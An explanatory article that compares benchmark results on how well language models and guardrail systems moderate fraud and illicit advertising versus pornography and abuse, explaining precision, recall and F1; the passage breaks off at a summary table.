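# Why language models moderate fraud and illicit advertising less well than pornography or abuse

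## What are these categories, and how is a moderation model scored?

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, message or advertisement breaks a platform's rules or the law, and if so, which category the violation falls under. Human reviewers and software share the work. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) describes growing interest in giving more of it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

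Language models given only a prompt often score much lower on fraud and illicit advertising than on pornography or abuse. The gap is much smaller in some models with extra training, and a few of these score higher on fraud and illicit advertising. A low score can mean that the model misses scams or that honest sellers lose their posts, so how the score is calculated matters as much as how the categories are defined.

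### The categories

Pornography is sexually explicit material, such as a post that describes a sex act in detail and links to a video of it. Platforms define it largely by what a viewer can see. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* rule for Facebook lists body parts and acts, then makes exceptions for contexts such as breastfeeding, protest and medicine.

Abuse covers insults (such as "Nobody here can stand you, you pathetic idiot"), harassment and hate speech. The wording itself is usually offensive.

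Fraud, or a "scam" in everyday language, is content that deceives people in order to take their money, accounts or data. An example is a message that reads "Your parcel is at our depot, pay the £1.45 redelivery fee before midnight" when there is no parcel and the link leads to a page that collects card numbers. A real courier might send nearly the same words. Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* lists dozens of variants, including loans that require an advance fee and giveaways that promise cash to anyone who registers on an outside site.

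Illicit advertising offers an illegal or prohibited product or service, whether or not it deceives the buyer. A post offering "Strong sleeping tablets, no prescription, posted same day" breaks the rules even if the customer receives exactly the tablets advertised. Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services* bans such offers for drugs, endangered species, forged documents and much else, and for most of them the offer alone is a violation.

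Covert advertising is a separate offence from illicit advertising, despite the similar name. A covert advertisement is a paid promotion that looks like an ordinary post. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, defines it as a post whose author is promoting something for direct payment from the brand and deliberately makes the post look like regular content. Someone who writes "so glad I tried this face cream" without disclosing the manufacturer's fee meets both conditions. The cream is legal and may be good, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in its guide to native advertising, treats a misleading format as deceptive even when every claim about the product is true. By contrast, the seller of sleeping tablets posts an open offer, and the problem is the goods.

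Regulators also separate these offences. The European Union's category list for transparency reports, as reproduced by the trading platform eToro (2025), puts hidden advertising under consumer information. The version from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, has separate headings for fraud and for unsafe or prohibited products. A model's score on hidden advertising is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect drug dealing.

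### How a language model does the sorting

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the task out as classification. A prompt $q$ joins three pieces of text: an instruction, a policy and the content under review. Given that prompt, the model assigns a probability to each available label:

$$P_\theta(y = y_i \mid q), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_K$ are the labels, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With $K = 2$, the model can only label a post as "violation" or "no violation". Sorting posts by type requires a larger $K$.

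The prompt might tell the model to act as a reviewer, list the categories, give some rules, present one post and ask for one category name in reply. *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a template of this form. The model must choose a single category even when a post could fit more than one, such as a post that offers forged bank statements and whose author intends to take the money and disappear.

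The rules are optional, and their length varies widely. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 at Meta. They split a policy into its labels (what to flag), its rationale (why) and its details (how to apply the labels, including exceptions). A prompt can include any of these parts, and a model given only the label "fraud" has to rely on its general training for the rest. Some models are built to apply a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy from the developer and returns a label with an explanation. Neumann and Turk caution that a policy in a prompt cannot fully control a model's behaviour.

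Prompts can also differ in how much content they include. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, while the template from Liu and colleagues has a field only for the text.

Researchers then have a choice about how much help to give the model:

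- In zero-shot prompting, the model classifies without labelled examples or extra training. It may still receive written rules.
- In-context learning adds a few labelled examples to the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of the task, which changes its weights.

Zheng and colleagues tested all three on covert advertisements. A zero-shot score reflects what a model already associates with a word like "fraud", plus whatever the prompt adds. A fine-tuned score depends more on what the model can learn from examples, so the same model can score poorly on a category under one procedure and well under the other.

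### Moderating posts and guarding a chatbot

Many published scores for "harmful content detection" are for guardrail models, whose job is different from content moderation. They are trained to flag unsafe text, usually the inputs and outputs of a chatbot. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *POLY-GUARD* that developers want these models because training the chatbot itself to behave safely is expensive and hard to update, and users find ways around it. A small separate model is easier to revise when the policy changes.

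Chatbot safety and platform moderation share more vocabulary than content. In a fraud case, a chatbot guard might see a user ask for "a text that looks like it's from a bank and gets people to enter their password", which makes the criminal purpose clear. A platform moderator sees only the finished text, which its author wrote to look harmless. The scope also differs. Liu and colleagues leave out bomb-making instructions, a standard concern in chatbot safety, because they want content that a platform would typically detect and remove soon after publication.

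Majumdar and colleagues tested the guardrail model Llama Guard on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. It scored 0.14 out of a possible 1 on F1, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. The general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the platform's full policy did not close the gap. Only about 27 of the posts (2.7%) were violations, so the second decimal place of these scores means little, but the difference is still large enough to make a guardrail benchmark a poor guide to performance on platform posts.

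### Counting the errors

Suppose a model sorts 160 posts, and careful human reviewers have already determined the correct label for each. A confusion table compares the model's labels with the correct ones. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each row is a correct label and each column is the model's answer.

| Correct label | Abuse | Fraud | Illicit advertising | No violation | Total |
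|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Fraud | 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Illicit advertising | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No violation | 2 | 1 | 20 | 77 | 100 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 160 |

Scoring goes one category at a time. For fraud:

- A true positive (TP) is a scam that the model labels as fraud. There are 9.
- A false positive (FP) is anything else that the model labels as fraud. There is 1, a permitted post.
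- A false negative (FN) is a scam that the model labels as something else. There are 11. Nine of them pass as permitted posts, and two end up under illicit advertising.

The other 139 posts are true negatives because they are not fraud and the model does not label them as fraud. The two scams that the model labels as illicit advertising count twice, as false negatives for fraud and as false positives for illicit advertising. Confusing neighbouring categories therefore lowers the scores for both, even if the platform would have removed the post either way.

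Precision is the share of the items the model puts in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging in a category that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For fraud, precision is 9/10 = 0.90 and recall is 9/20 = 0.45, so F1 is (2 × 0.90 × 0.45) / (0.90 + 0.45) = 0.60.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Majumdar and colleagues found that Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of about 0.12 on the random posts. It flagged almost nothing, but everything it flagged was a violation. The ordinary average of those two scores is 0.56, while the F1 is 0.22.

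### The same score from opposite mistakes

In the table, the model labels 40 posts as illicit advertising, and 18 of those labels are correct, so precision is 0.45. It finds 18 of the 20 real cases, so recall is 0.90. F1 is again 0.60.

A platform that used this model would fail to label more than half of the scams as fraud, and would leave nine of them up with no label at all. It would remove nearly all the illicit advertisements, but also 20 innocent posts, perhaps from people selling second-hand phones. The platform would need to flag more posts for fraud and do roughly the opposite for illicit advertising, but the F1 score doesn't show which change a category needs.

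Models with nearly equal F1 scores can make very different errors. On the covert advertisements in *CHASM*, Zheng and colleagues report a zero-shot F1 of 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 0.422 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen had a precision of 0.473 and a recall of 0.378, so it missed about six in ten covert advertisements. Gemini had a recall of 0.921 and missed very few, but its precision was only 0.273, which means nearly three-quarters of what it flagged was not covert advertising.

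Precision also depends on prevalence, which is the share of all items that belong to a category. Violations are far more common in the invented table than in a live feed.

### One number for all the categories

Papers often compress a whole table into a single figure. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all $K$ categories, so each category has equal weight however many posts it contains. Micro-F1 first adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across the categories and then applies the formula once:

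$$\text{Macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k, \qquad \text{Micro-F1} = \frac{2 \sum TP_k}{2 \sum TP_k + \sum FP_k + \sum FN_k}$$

In the table, F1 is 0.90 for abuse, 0.60 for fraud, 0.60 for illicit advertising and 0.81 for "no violation". Macro-F1 is their average, 0.73. The model gets 122 posts right and 38 wrong. Each wrong answer is a false positive for one category and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 is 244/320, or 0.76. When every post gets exactly one label and the calculation includes every category, micro-F1 equals the share of correct answers.

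Micro-F1 is higher here because the 100 permitted posts dominate the total and the model does fairly well on them. If the sums leave out "no violation" and include only the three kinds of violation, micro-F1 falls to 0.69, even though the model is the same. Readers also need the score for each category, because an average of 0.73 or 0.76 doesn't show that the model scores 0.90 on abuse and 0.60 on fraud.

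### Four candidate explanations

One possible reason fraud and illicit advertising score lower is that their boundaries are unclear. Meta lists the sale of fake reviews under both fraud and restricted goods. If the rules overlap, human reviewers should also disagree about such posts, and many of the model's errors should be posts it assigned to the neighbouring category.

Another possible explanation is that the text lacks the facts needed to decide. The message about the parcel is a scam only because there is no parcel. For loan offers, Meta also considers whether the poster is a verified bank, which a model can't determine from the text alone. If so, a model needs more information about the sender or the link, and getting better at reading the same text would help little.

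People who sell banned goods or run scams want to reach customers without alerting the platform, so they swap key words for emoji or similar-sounding words and change their approach when the old one stops working. A model's scores should therefore drop on reworded posts and on posts newer than its training data.

Finally, the model may lack the rules or the training. Developers can test this directly by adding written rules to the prompt or fine-tuning on labelled examples, then checking whether moderation improves more for fraud and illicit advertising than for pornography and abuse. All four explanations could contribute to the same missed scam.

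## How large is the gap when one benchmark measures all the categories?

ChineseHarm-Bench is a test set of 6,000 Chinese texts, with 1,000 in each of six categories: abuse, pornography, gambling, fraud, illicit advertising and "non-violation" (permitted text). Liu and colleagues, from Zhejiang University, the technology company Tencent and the National University of Singapore, published it in June 2025. The benchmark tests each model on all six categories with the same prompt.

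Eight large models, given a prompt without written rules, averaged an F1 of 0.78 on abuse, 0.72 on pornography, 0.49 on illicit advertising and 0.46 on fraud.

### Real violations and borrowed harmless text

The violating texts come from the internal records of one of China's largest social platforms, which supplied about 15,000 examples of each violation. Liu and colleagues do not name the platform in their paper, but on the project's code page, zjunlp's *ChineseHarm-Bench*, they thank Tencent for the dataset. Records like these leave out scams that both the platform's software and its moderators missed, so the fraud in the benchmark is probably easier to detect than the full range of fraud on the platform.

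The researchers picked the most frequent kinds of violation in the database and merged some closely related ones. Their fraud category covers phishing, scam advertisements and impersonation. Their illicit advertising category includes ads for unlicensed drugs, counterfeit goods and prohibited services. The benchmark classifies promotion of betting sites, which is illegal in China, as gambling, and offers of paid sex as pornography. Both would count as illicit advertising on a broad definition, so the benchmark's category excludes two of the more recognisable illicit trades.

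To get a varied sample, Liu and colleagues removed duplicates and used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort each category into 100 clusters of similar texts and drew 20 texts at random from each cluster, which gave them 2,000 candidates per category. A common scam script that fills a huge cluster contributes 20 texts, the same number as an obscure script with a small cluster. The scores therefore measure how well a model handles a variety of scams. They are a weaker guide to the share of all scam messages it would catch, since a few scripts may account for most of those messages.

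The permitted texts come from a different source. Liu and colleagues took them from Alpaca-Chinese, a collection of about 52,000 responses for training chatbots to follow instructions, although their abstract describes all 6,000 samples as real-world data. A chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis looks nothing like a message about an unpaid parcel fee. The benchmark has few, if any, hard negatives (permitted items that closely resemble a violation, such as genuine courier messages or lawful loan offers). A model that labelled every job advert as fraud would lose very little on this benchmark, but it would drive honest recruiters off a real platform.

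The scores for fraud and illicit advertising are probably too high for this reason. The omission's effect on the gap is less clear, because abuse and pornography also have innocent lookalikes, such as banter between friends and sexual health advice.

### One annotator per label

Three professional annotators checked the candidates. In each of three practice rounds, they checked 100 random texts per category and discussed unclear cases with the researchers. Each annotator then took charge of two categories, discarding texts that didn't belong and writing down their rules as they went. Liu and colleagues drew the final 1,000 texts per category at random from those that remained.

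In this last stage, only one person checked each text. The texts already had a label from the platform, so the annotators were mostly confirming existing judgements, and the researchers decided that a second check was not worth the time and money. They report no measure of annotator agreement, so readers cannot tell whether the fraud labels are less reliable than the abuse labels, or whether annotators differed on where fraud ends and illicit advertising begins.

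Occasional label errors could not produce a gap this large on their own. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 fraud labels were wrong. A perfect model would disagree with those 100 and match the rest, for a recall of 0.90, a precision of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.95. Label errors would have to be very common in fraud, and rare in abuse, to account for the difference between 0.46 and 0.78.

Each text has a single label. If a text involved several violations, the team labeled it with the main one, or discarded it if none was clearly the main one. Some of the discarded texts were presumably on the border between fraud and illicit advertising, where a model would also struggle, so discarding them may have made the gap look smaller than it is.

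In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) criticise ChineseHarm-Bench and similar datasets for this simplification, because real posts often break several rules at once. In their own benchmark, 81% of the violating texts have more than one label, but they made many of these by merging simpler texts, so the figure does not estimate how often violations overlap on a platform. They also object that such benchmarks use fixed rules, while real policies differ between platforms and change over time.

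### The scores without rules

Liu and colleagues asked the model, in Chinese, to judge whether a text is fit to publish under Chinese law and content-safety standards. For the scores below, their prompt contained no rules, so the model had only the category names to go on. Some of these names are less clear than their English translations. The name for illicit advertising literally means "black-industry advertising", and "black industry" is a Chinese expression for the underground trade that serves online crime. A model that took the name to mean any advertisement for something illegal would classify some texts differently from the annotators.

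These are the F1 scores for the eight large models, with the average of each column in the last row:

| Model | Abuse | Pornography | Gambling | Illicit ads | Fraud | Non-violation | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
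| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The average score for abuse and pornography is 0.27 higher than the average for fraud and illicit advertising. The gap appears in all eight models, ranging from about 0.18 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The contrast is especially clear for abuse, where the lowest score is 0.71, compared with highest scores of 0.63 on fraud and 0.65 on illicit advertising.

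Low prevalence cannot explain the gap, because every category in ChineseHarm-Bench is the same size, and a model that guessed at random would score about 0.17 on each. But the equal sizes make the benchmark unlike a live feed. Five in six of its texts are violations, compared with 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues studied.

OpenAI's o3-mini is the one exception to the usual order, scoring 0.57 on fraud and 0.55 on pornography. With 1,000 texts in a category, chance alone can move a score by about 0.03 in either direction, so the two results are effectively tied. The model's profile is still odd, because fraud is its second-best category and illicit advertising, at 0.22, is by far its worst.

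The scores don't clearly show whether fraud or illicit advertising is harder to moderate. Four models score lower on fraud and four on illicit advertising. Fraud has the lower average only because of the two Claude models. Without them, the averages are 0.55 for fraud and 0.48 for illicit advertising, and the overall gap shrinks from 0.27 to 0.23.

On the same 1,000 scams, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.63 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.11, which is lower than random guessing. Sonnet matched or beat Gemini on every other category except abuse, so its low score on fraud must be due in large part to how it interpreted the label, not just to how hard the scams are to understand.

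Many gambling posts also advertise an illegal service, yet the average score for gambling is 0.69, close to the one for pornography. The models therefore don't seem to have trouble with commercial violations in general, and whatever lowers their scores on fraud and illicit advertising affects gambling much less.

Liu and colleagues also prompted four small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (weights). The categories did not keep the same order in these models. The 1.5-billion model scored 0.47 on fraud and 0.08 on pornography. The 7-billion model scored 0.09 on fraud, well below the 3-billion model's 0.38. None of the four had a macro-F1 above 0.46, and the smallest scored zero on four of the six categories. These results mostly show that the models couldn't do the task without help, so I wouldn't read much into which category scored higher.

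### Missed scams or false alarms?

Liu and colleagues publish only F1 scores, without precision, recall or a confusion table, so for most of the models readers can't tell whether the errors were mostly missed scams or false alarms. GPT-4o's F1 score of 0.59 on fraud could mean that it found only 42% of the scams with no false alarms, or that it found every scam but only 42% of what it labelled as fraud was fraud.

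For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Each category contains 1,000 texts, so the F1 formula becomes:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + 1000}$$

A fraud score of 0.11 requires either very few true positives or very many false positives, and Sonnet's scores in the other categories limit the false positives. Because precision cannot exceed 1, recall in any category must be at least $F1/(2 - F1)$. Sonnet scored 0.76 for gambling, so its recall there was at least 0.61 and it mislabelled at most about 390 of the 1,000 gambling texts. The same limits for the five categories other than fraud add up to about 2,100 texts. Even if Sonnet had labelled all of these as fraud, a fraud score of 0.11 would allow at most about 190 true positives. It therefore failed to label at least four in five scams as fraud.

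Sonnet also can't have labelled all of those scams harmless. Given its score of 0.80 on non-violation, at most about 500 violations can have received that label, so at least 300 or so of the missed scams must have been put in another violation category or received no usable answer. Illicit advertising is the obvious candidate, given Sonnet's lower score there, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures. If Sonnet did label them illicit advertising, a platform would still have removed them, and the score of 0.11 exaggerates the harm.

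The message zjunlp uses to demonstrate the software on the project's code page shows how easily this could happen. It offers work sending text messages, with no deposit required. It might be advertising a fake job, recruiting for a spam operation or offering legitimate casual work.

The non-violation scores suggest that models also miss many violations. The average score is only 0.71, even though chatbot answers should be easy to tell apart from insults and scams. If a model correctly passed all 1,000 harmless texts, a score of 0.71 would mean that it also passed about 820 of the 5,000 violations. F1 alone doesn't show how many of those were scams, but anyone who reruns the models could find out, because zjunlp has released the test file and a script that compares each predicted label with the correct one.

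Liu and colleagues conclude that current models are still far from matching human annotators. They may be right, but they don't report how well people sort the same texts when given the same prompt. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the models' shortfall on fraud a careful human reader would share.

### Newer models

All eight large models date from 2024 or early 2025. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuvion LLM*, ran newer ones on the benchmark. They work at Alibaba, and Yuvion is their own family of models with extra training for content moderation. They report these macro-F1 scores, converted here to a scale from 0 to 1:

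| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Yuvion-32B | 0.979 |
| Yuvion-8B | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.908 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.544 |

Most of these scores are far above 0.73, the best result without rules in 2025. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, however. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both, and its score fell from 0.73 to 0.544. Ma and colleagues gave the models a short description of the available labels, which may have provided more or less help than the original prompt. DeepSeek-R1 also did unusually badly on two of their English tests of toxic language, scoring 0.345 and 0.380 where every other model scored at least 0.67. This suggests a problem with how their set-up handled DeepSeek-R1's answers, though they do not discuss one.

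Another strange result is that Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, beat both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, the much larger model from its own family. A difference in general ability is unlikely to explain this.

Ma and colleagues do not break these results down by category, so we can't tell whether the gap persists in newer prompted models. GPT-5.4's average of 0.853 could come from scoring about 0.85 in every category, or from perfect scores in four categories and 0.56 each on fraud and illicit advertising, which would be a wider gap than the one in 2025. The category scores for the eight older models are therefore a poor basis for claims about what current models can do.

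Yuvion-32B's average of 0.979 across the six categories is high enough to rule out a large gap. Even if it scored a perfect 1.00 on the other five, it must have scored at least 0.87 on fraud, and the same is true of illicit advertising. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so some of its texts may have been in Yuvion's training data. If they were not, extra training has brought at least one model to within 0.13 of a perfect score on the same scams that Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost entirely failed to label.

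## Do other benchmarks put the categories in the same order?

Other benchmarks only partly match the order in ChineseHarm-Bench, where models scored much higher on abuse and pornography than on illicit advertising and fraud. The violations in ChineseHarm-Bench all come from one Chinese platform. In tests with other languages and material, models still tend to score well on sexual text, but abuse ranks near the top in some tests and last in others. Few tests give fraud its own category. In one that does, GPT-4o detected fraud more often than hate speech.

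The tests also use different tasks. ChineseHarm-Bench requires a model to name the right category. Others only require it to decide whether a text breaks the rules, and their results are broken down by kind of violation. A model that flags a scam but calls it hate speech gets full credit on those tests and none on ChineseHarm-Bench.

### Hostile and deceptive posts on Instagram

Poly-Guard, an English-language benchmark for guardrail models, comes closest to the Chinese result. For its social media section, Kang and colleagues had a language model condense the written policies of six platforms into 695 rules. Models with little safety training then wrote posts that break each rule. A further prompt turned each violation into a permitted post with as few changes as possible, so an offer of stolen gift cards might become a warning about them. Some items also add a request to a chatbot, such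 as asking it to improve the post's tone, so the test mixes platform and chatbot moderation.

These pairs provide the hard negatives that ChineseHarm-Bench lacks. They also make half the items violations, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67.

On the Instagram rules, 19 guardrail models averaged 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. The hate speech score is only slightly better than a model would get by flagging everything. The identity misrepresentation score implies that, with equal numbers of violations and permitted posts, the models missed more than half of the violations on average.

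Identity misrepresentation is related to fraud, but a fake profile may never ask anyone for money. Instagram's list has separate rules for fraud and scams, and for drugs, weapons and other regulated goods. Kang and colleagues chose these two categories to show how widely the scores vary, so the typical difference between hostile and deceptive posts is probably smaller than 0.44.

Across the social media posts, the models had an average precision of 0.701 and recall of 0.479, so they missed about half of the violations. Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrail models tend to limit false alarms but miss more violations as a result.

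Some categories' scores changed a great deal between versions of the same model. Kang and colleagues ran four versions of Meta's Llama Guard on the Instagram rules, and the average F1 across 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the original to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. Misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, and platform abuse, which includes evading enforcement, rose from 0.151 to 0.440. Hate speech peaked at 0.777 in Llama Guard 3 and fell to 0.734 in Llama Guard 4. Someone who tested only the original might have concluded that misinformation was almost impossible to detect, but in Llama Guard 4 its score was within 0.05 of the score for hate speech.

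### Fraud as one crime among many

Many benchmarks put fraud in a broad category with other crimes. For example, *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small moderation model that the Singapore government uses. The model's "misconduct" category has a lower level for socially unacceptable behaviour and a higher one for illegal activity, which includes fraud.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with commercial and open models on several benchmarks. RabakBench tests moderation in the languages of Singapore, including Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese and Malay. BeaverTails consists of English questions to a chatbot and the answers. The table gives F1 scores for the five systems with results in all three categories:

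| System | RabakBench: illegal misconduct | RabakBench: explicit sexual content | RabakBench: insults | BeaverTails: illegal misconduct | BeaverTails: explicit sexual content | BeaverTails: insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.591 | 0.488 | 0.561 | 0.612 | 0.446 | 0.410 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.475 | 0.597 | 0.298 | 0.614 | 0.544 | 0.498 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.302 | 0.510 | 0.407 | 0.433 | 0.410 | 0.430 |
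| OpenAI Moderation | 0.260 | 0.444 | 0.505 | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.392 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.600 | 0.420 | 0.006 |

On RabakBench, the order of the categories differs between systems. LionGuard 2 does best on misconduct, while Google's and OpenAI's systems do worst on it. On BeaverTails, all five systems do best on illegal misconduct, although Google's margin over its next-best category is negligible.

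These results are weak evidence about fraud. Tan and colleagues count animal abuse, child abuse, drugs, weapons, theft, financial crime and terrorism in BeaverTails as illegal misconduct, so a model could miss every scam and still score well in that category. A category this broad also tends to contain more items, and higher prevalence raises precision.

LionGuard 2's order on RabakBench also depends on the severity level. At the lower level, its F1 is 0.772 for sexual content, which the model treats as anything sexual, and 0.459 for misconduct. Insults, which have no levels, score 0.561. That order resembles the Chinese one, with misconduct at the bottom. At the higher level, misconduct rises to 0.591 and sexual content falls to 0.488. The model evidently detects sexual content more easily than it identifies text that is too graphic for a general audience.

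### Tests where abuse scores lowest

*BIELIK GUARD* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) found hate speech harder to detect than crime in Polish texts. The researchers collected 6,885 chatbot prompts and social media posts, which more than 1,500 volunteers labelled. A text counted as belonging to a category, such as hate speech, if at least 60% of its raters said it did. The researchers trained two small classifiers on a third of the texts and tested them on the rest.

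The smaller and larger classifiers had F1 scores of 0.628 and 0.667 on hate, 0.707 and 0.716 on crime, and 0.742 and 0.750 on vulgar language. They scored 0.889 and 0.915 on sexual content, and close to 0.9 on self-harm.

Wróbel and colleagues think hate probably scores low because judgements of hate speech are subjective and depend on context. A shortage of examples can't explain the low score, because the dataset has about three times as many hateful texts as criminal ones. The test set contains only about 200 criminal texts, so the larger classifier's difference of 0.05 between crime and hate could be due to chance. The gap between either category and sexual content is much too large to be due to chance.

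"Crime" here means instructions or encouragement to commit crimes, including drug production and fraud. A request for help writing a phishing message would fit this definition, but the message itself might not, since it doesn't encourage its reader to commit a crime. The classifiers could therefore do well on this category and still miss the messages that scammers send.

Harassment was the weakest category in a test of platform moderation in English. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read a written policy and decide whether a text violates it. The texts came from open datasets. A tool built on GPT-4 did most of the labelling, and people reviewed the cases where two wordings of the same policy gave different answers.

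CoPE's F1 was 0.91 on hate speech, 0.90 on toxicity, 0.89 on sexual content and 0.88 on self-harm, but only 0.73 on harassment. GPT-4o, given the same policies, scored 0.82 on sexual content and 0.30 on harassment, where its precision was 1.00 but its recall was 0.17. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they can't tell whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the category is responsible.

The seven categories also included drug sales, a form of illicit advertising. Harassment scored lowest, at 0.73, so drug sales must have scored higher. At least one kind of illicit advertising can therefore score higher than one kind of abuse when a trained model has a clear policy.

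The test did not cover fraud, so it can't show whether harassment is harder than fraud. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intends, and fraud policies almost inevitably depend on both.

### A test with fraud above adult content

Falcon is a benchmark for chatbot moderation in which each item has an image, a user's request and a model's reply. Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, took the images and requests from existing safety datasets and had people label 1,800 items by hand. They report the share of each category that a model detected:

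| Category | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | FalconEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 41% | 57% | 51% |
| Adult content | 24% | 48% | 59% |
| Hate speech | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Economic harm | 1% | 31% | 31% |

GPT-4o detected a larger share of the fraud than of the adult content or hate speech. The ten-point gap between fraud and adult content could be chance, because the published percentages are consistent with samples of 288 fraud items and only 86 adult ones. The gap between fraud and hate speech is too large to dismiss as chance.

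Falcon, however, splits scams between two categories. "Fraud" includes phishing, impersonation and forged documents, while "economic harm" includes scams, deceptive investment advice and fake job offers. GPT-4o detected 57% of fraud and 31% of economic harm, so how easy a scam appears to detect depends on which category it falls under. These rates also leave out false alarms, so they favour a model that uses the label "fraud" freely.

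FalconEye is Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on other Falcon items. Before this training, the model detected fraud more often than adult content. Afterwards, it detected adult content more than twice as often as before, and more often than fraud. Both versions were tested on the same items, so the items' content alone can't have determined the order.

### Missing categories and badly placed thresholds

Some systems score very low because they have no category for the content. In Poly-Guard's finance section, users ask a chatbot for help with schemes such as money laundering or falsifying accounts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored 0.904 there, higher than any of the 19 guardrail models scored on any group of social media platforms. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero. Tan and colleagues list its categories as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, none of which covers money laundering.

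The same problem can make abuse look almost undetectable. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.030 on insults in RabakBench, but it has no category for insults, so Tan and colleagues had to use its "defamation" category. Insults such as calling someone an idiot are not usually defamation.

It also affects the most striking evidence of poor hate speech detection. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three moderation systems on 1,500 AI-generated images that eight people had labeled. OpenAI's service detected 30.4% of the sexually explicit images but only 4.3% of the hateful ones. The service had no specific hate speech category for this test, so the study used its highest score in any category. The 4.3% therefore measures how often the service flagged hateful images under categories meant for other content.

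The order differs between the other two systems. Amazon's Rekognition detected 70.7% of the sexual images and 6.8% of the hateful ones. Google's ShieldGemma detected 20.1% of the sexual images and 56.0% of the hateful ones, although most of what it flagged in each category was a false alarm. The study has no fraud category, and results for synthetic images are weak evidence about written posts.

Moderation systems often give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. They can miss violations because the threshold is too high or because the scores don't separate violations from permitted items well. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted item, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC of OpenAI's service was 0.92 for sexual images and 0.49 for hateful ones. A lower threshold would therefore catch many more of the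 sexual images, but no threshold would make the service useful for hateful ones.

The Polish classifiers show how much a threshold can affect crime detection. An early version flagged too many texts as criminal, so Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold without changing how they trained the model. They tested both versions on 520 toxic prompts, 97% of which concerned crime. The smaller model's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.56, while its precision rose only from 0.977 to 0.985.

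Thresholds don't explain the order of the Polish categories, though. On the main test set, the larger classifier's AUC was 0.993 for sexual content, 0.971 for crime and 0.934 for hate, the same order as the F1 scores.

### Which parts of the order hold up

The table below lists the results. Only the order within each row is meaningful, because the material and measures differ from row to row.

| Test | Material | Type of moderation | Measure | Order |
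|---|---|---|---|---|
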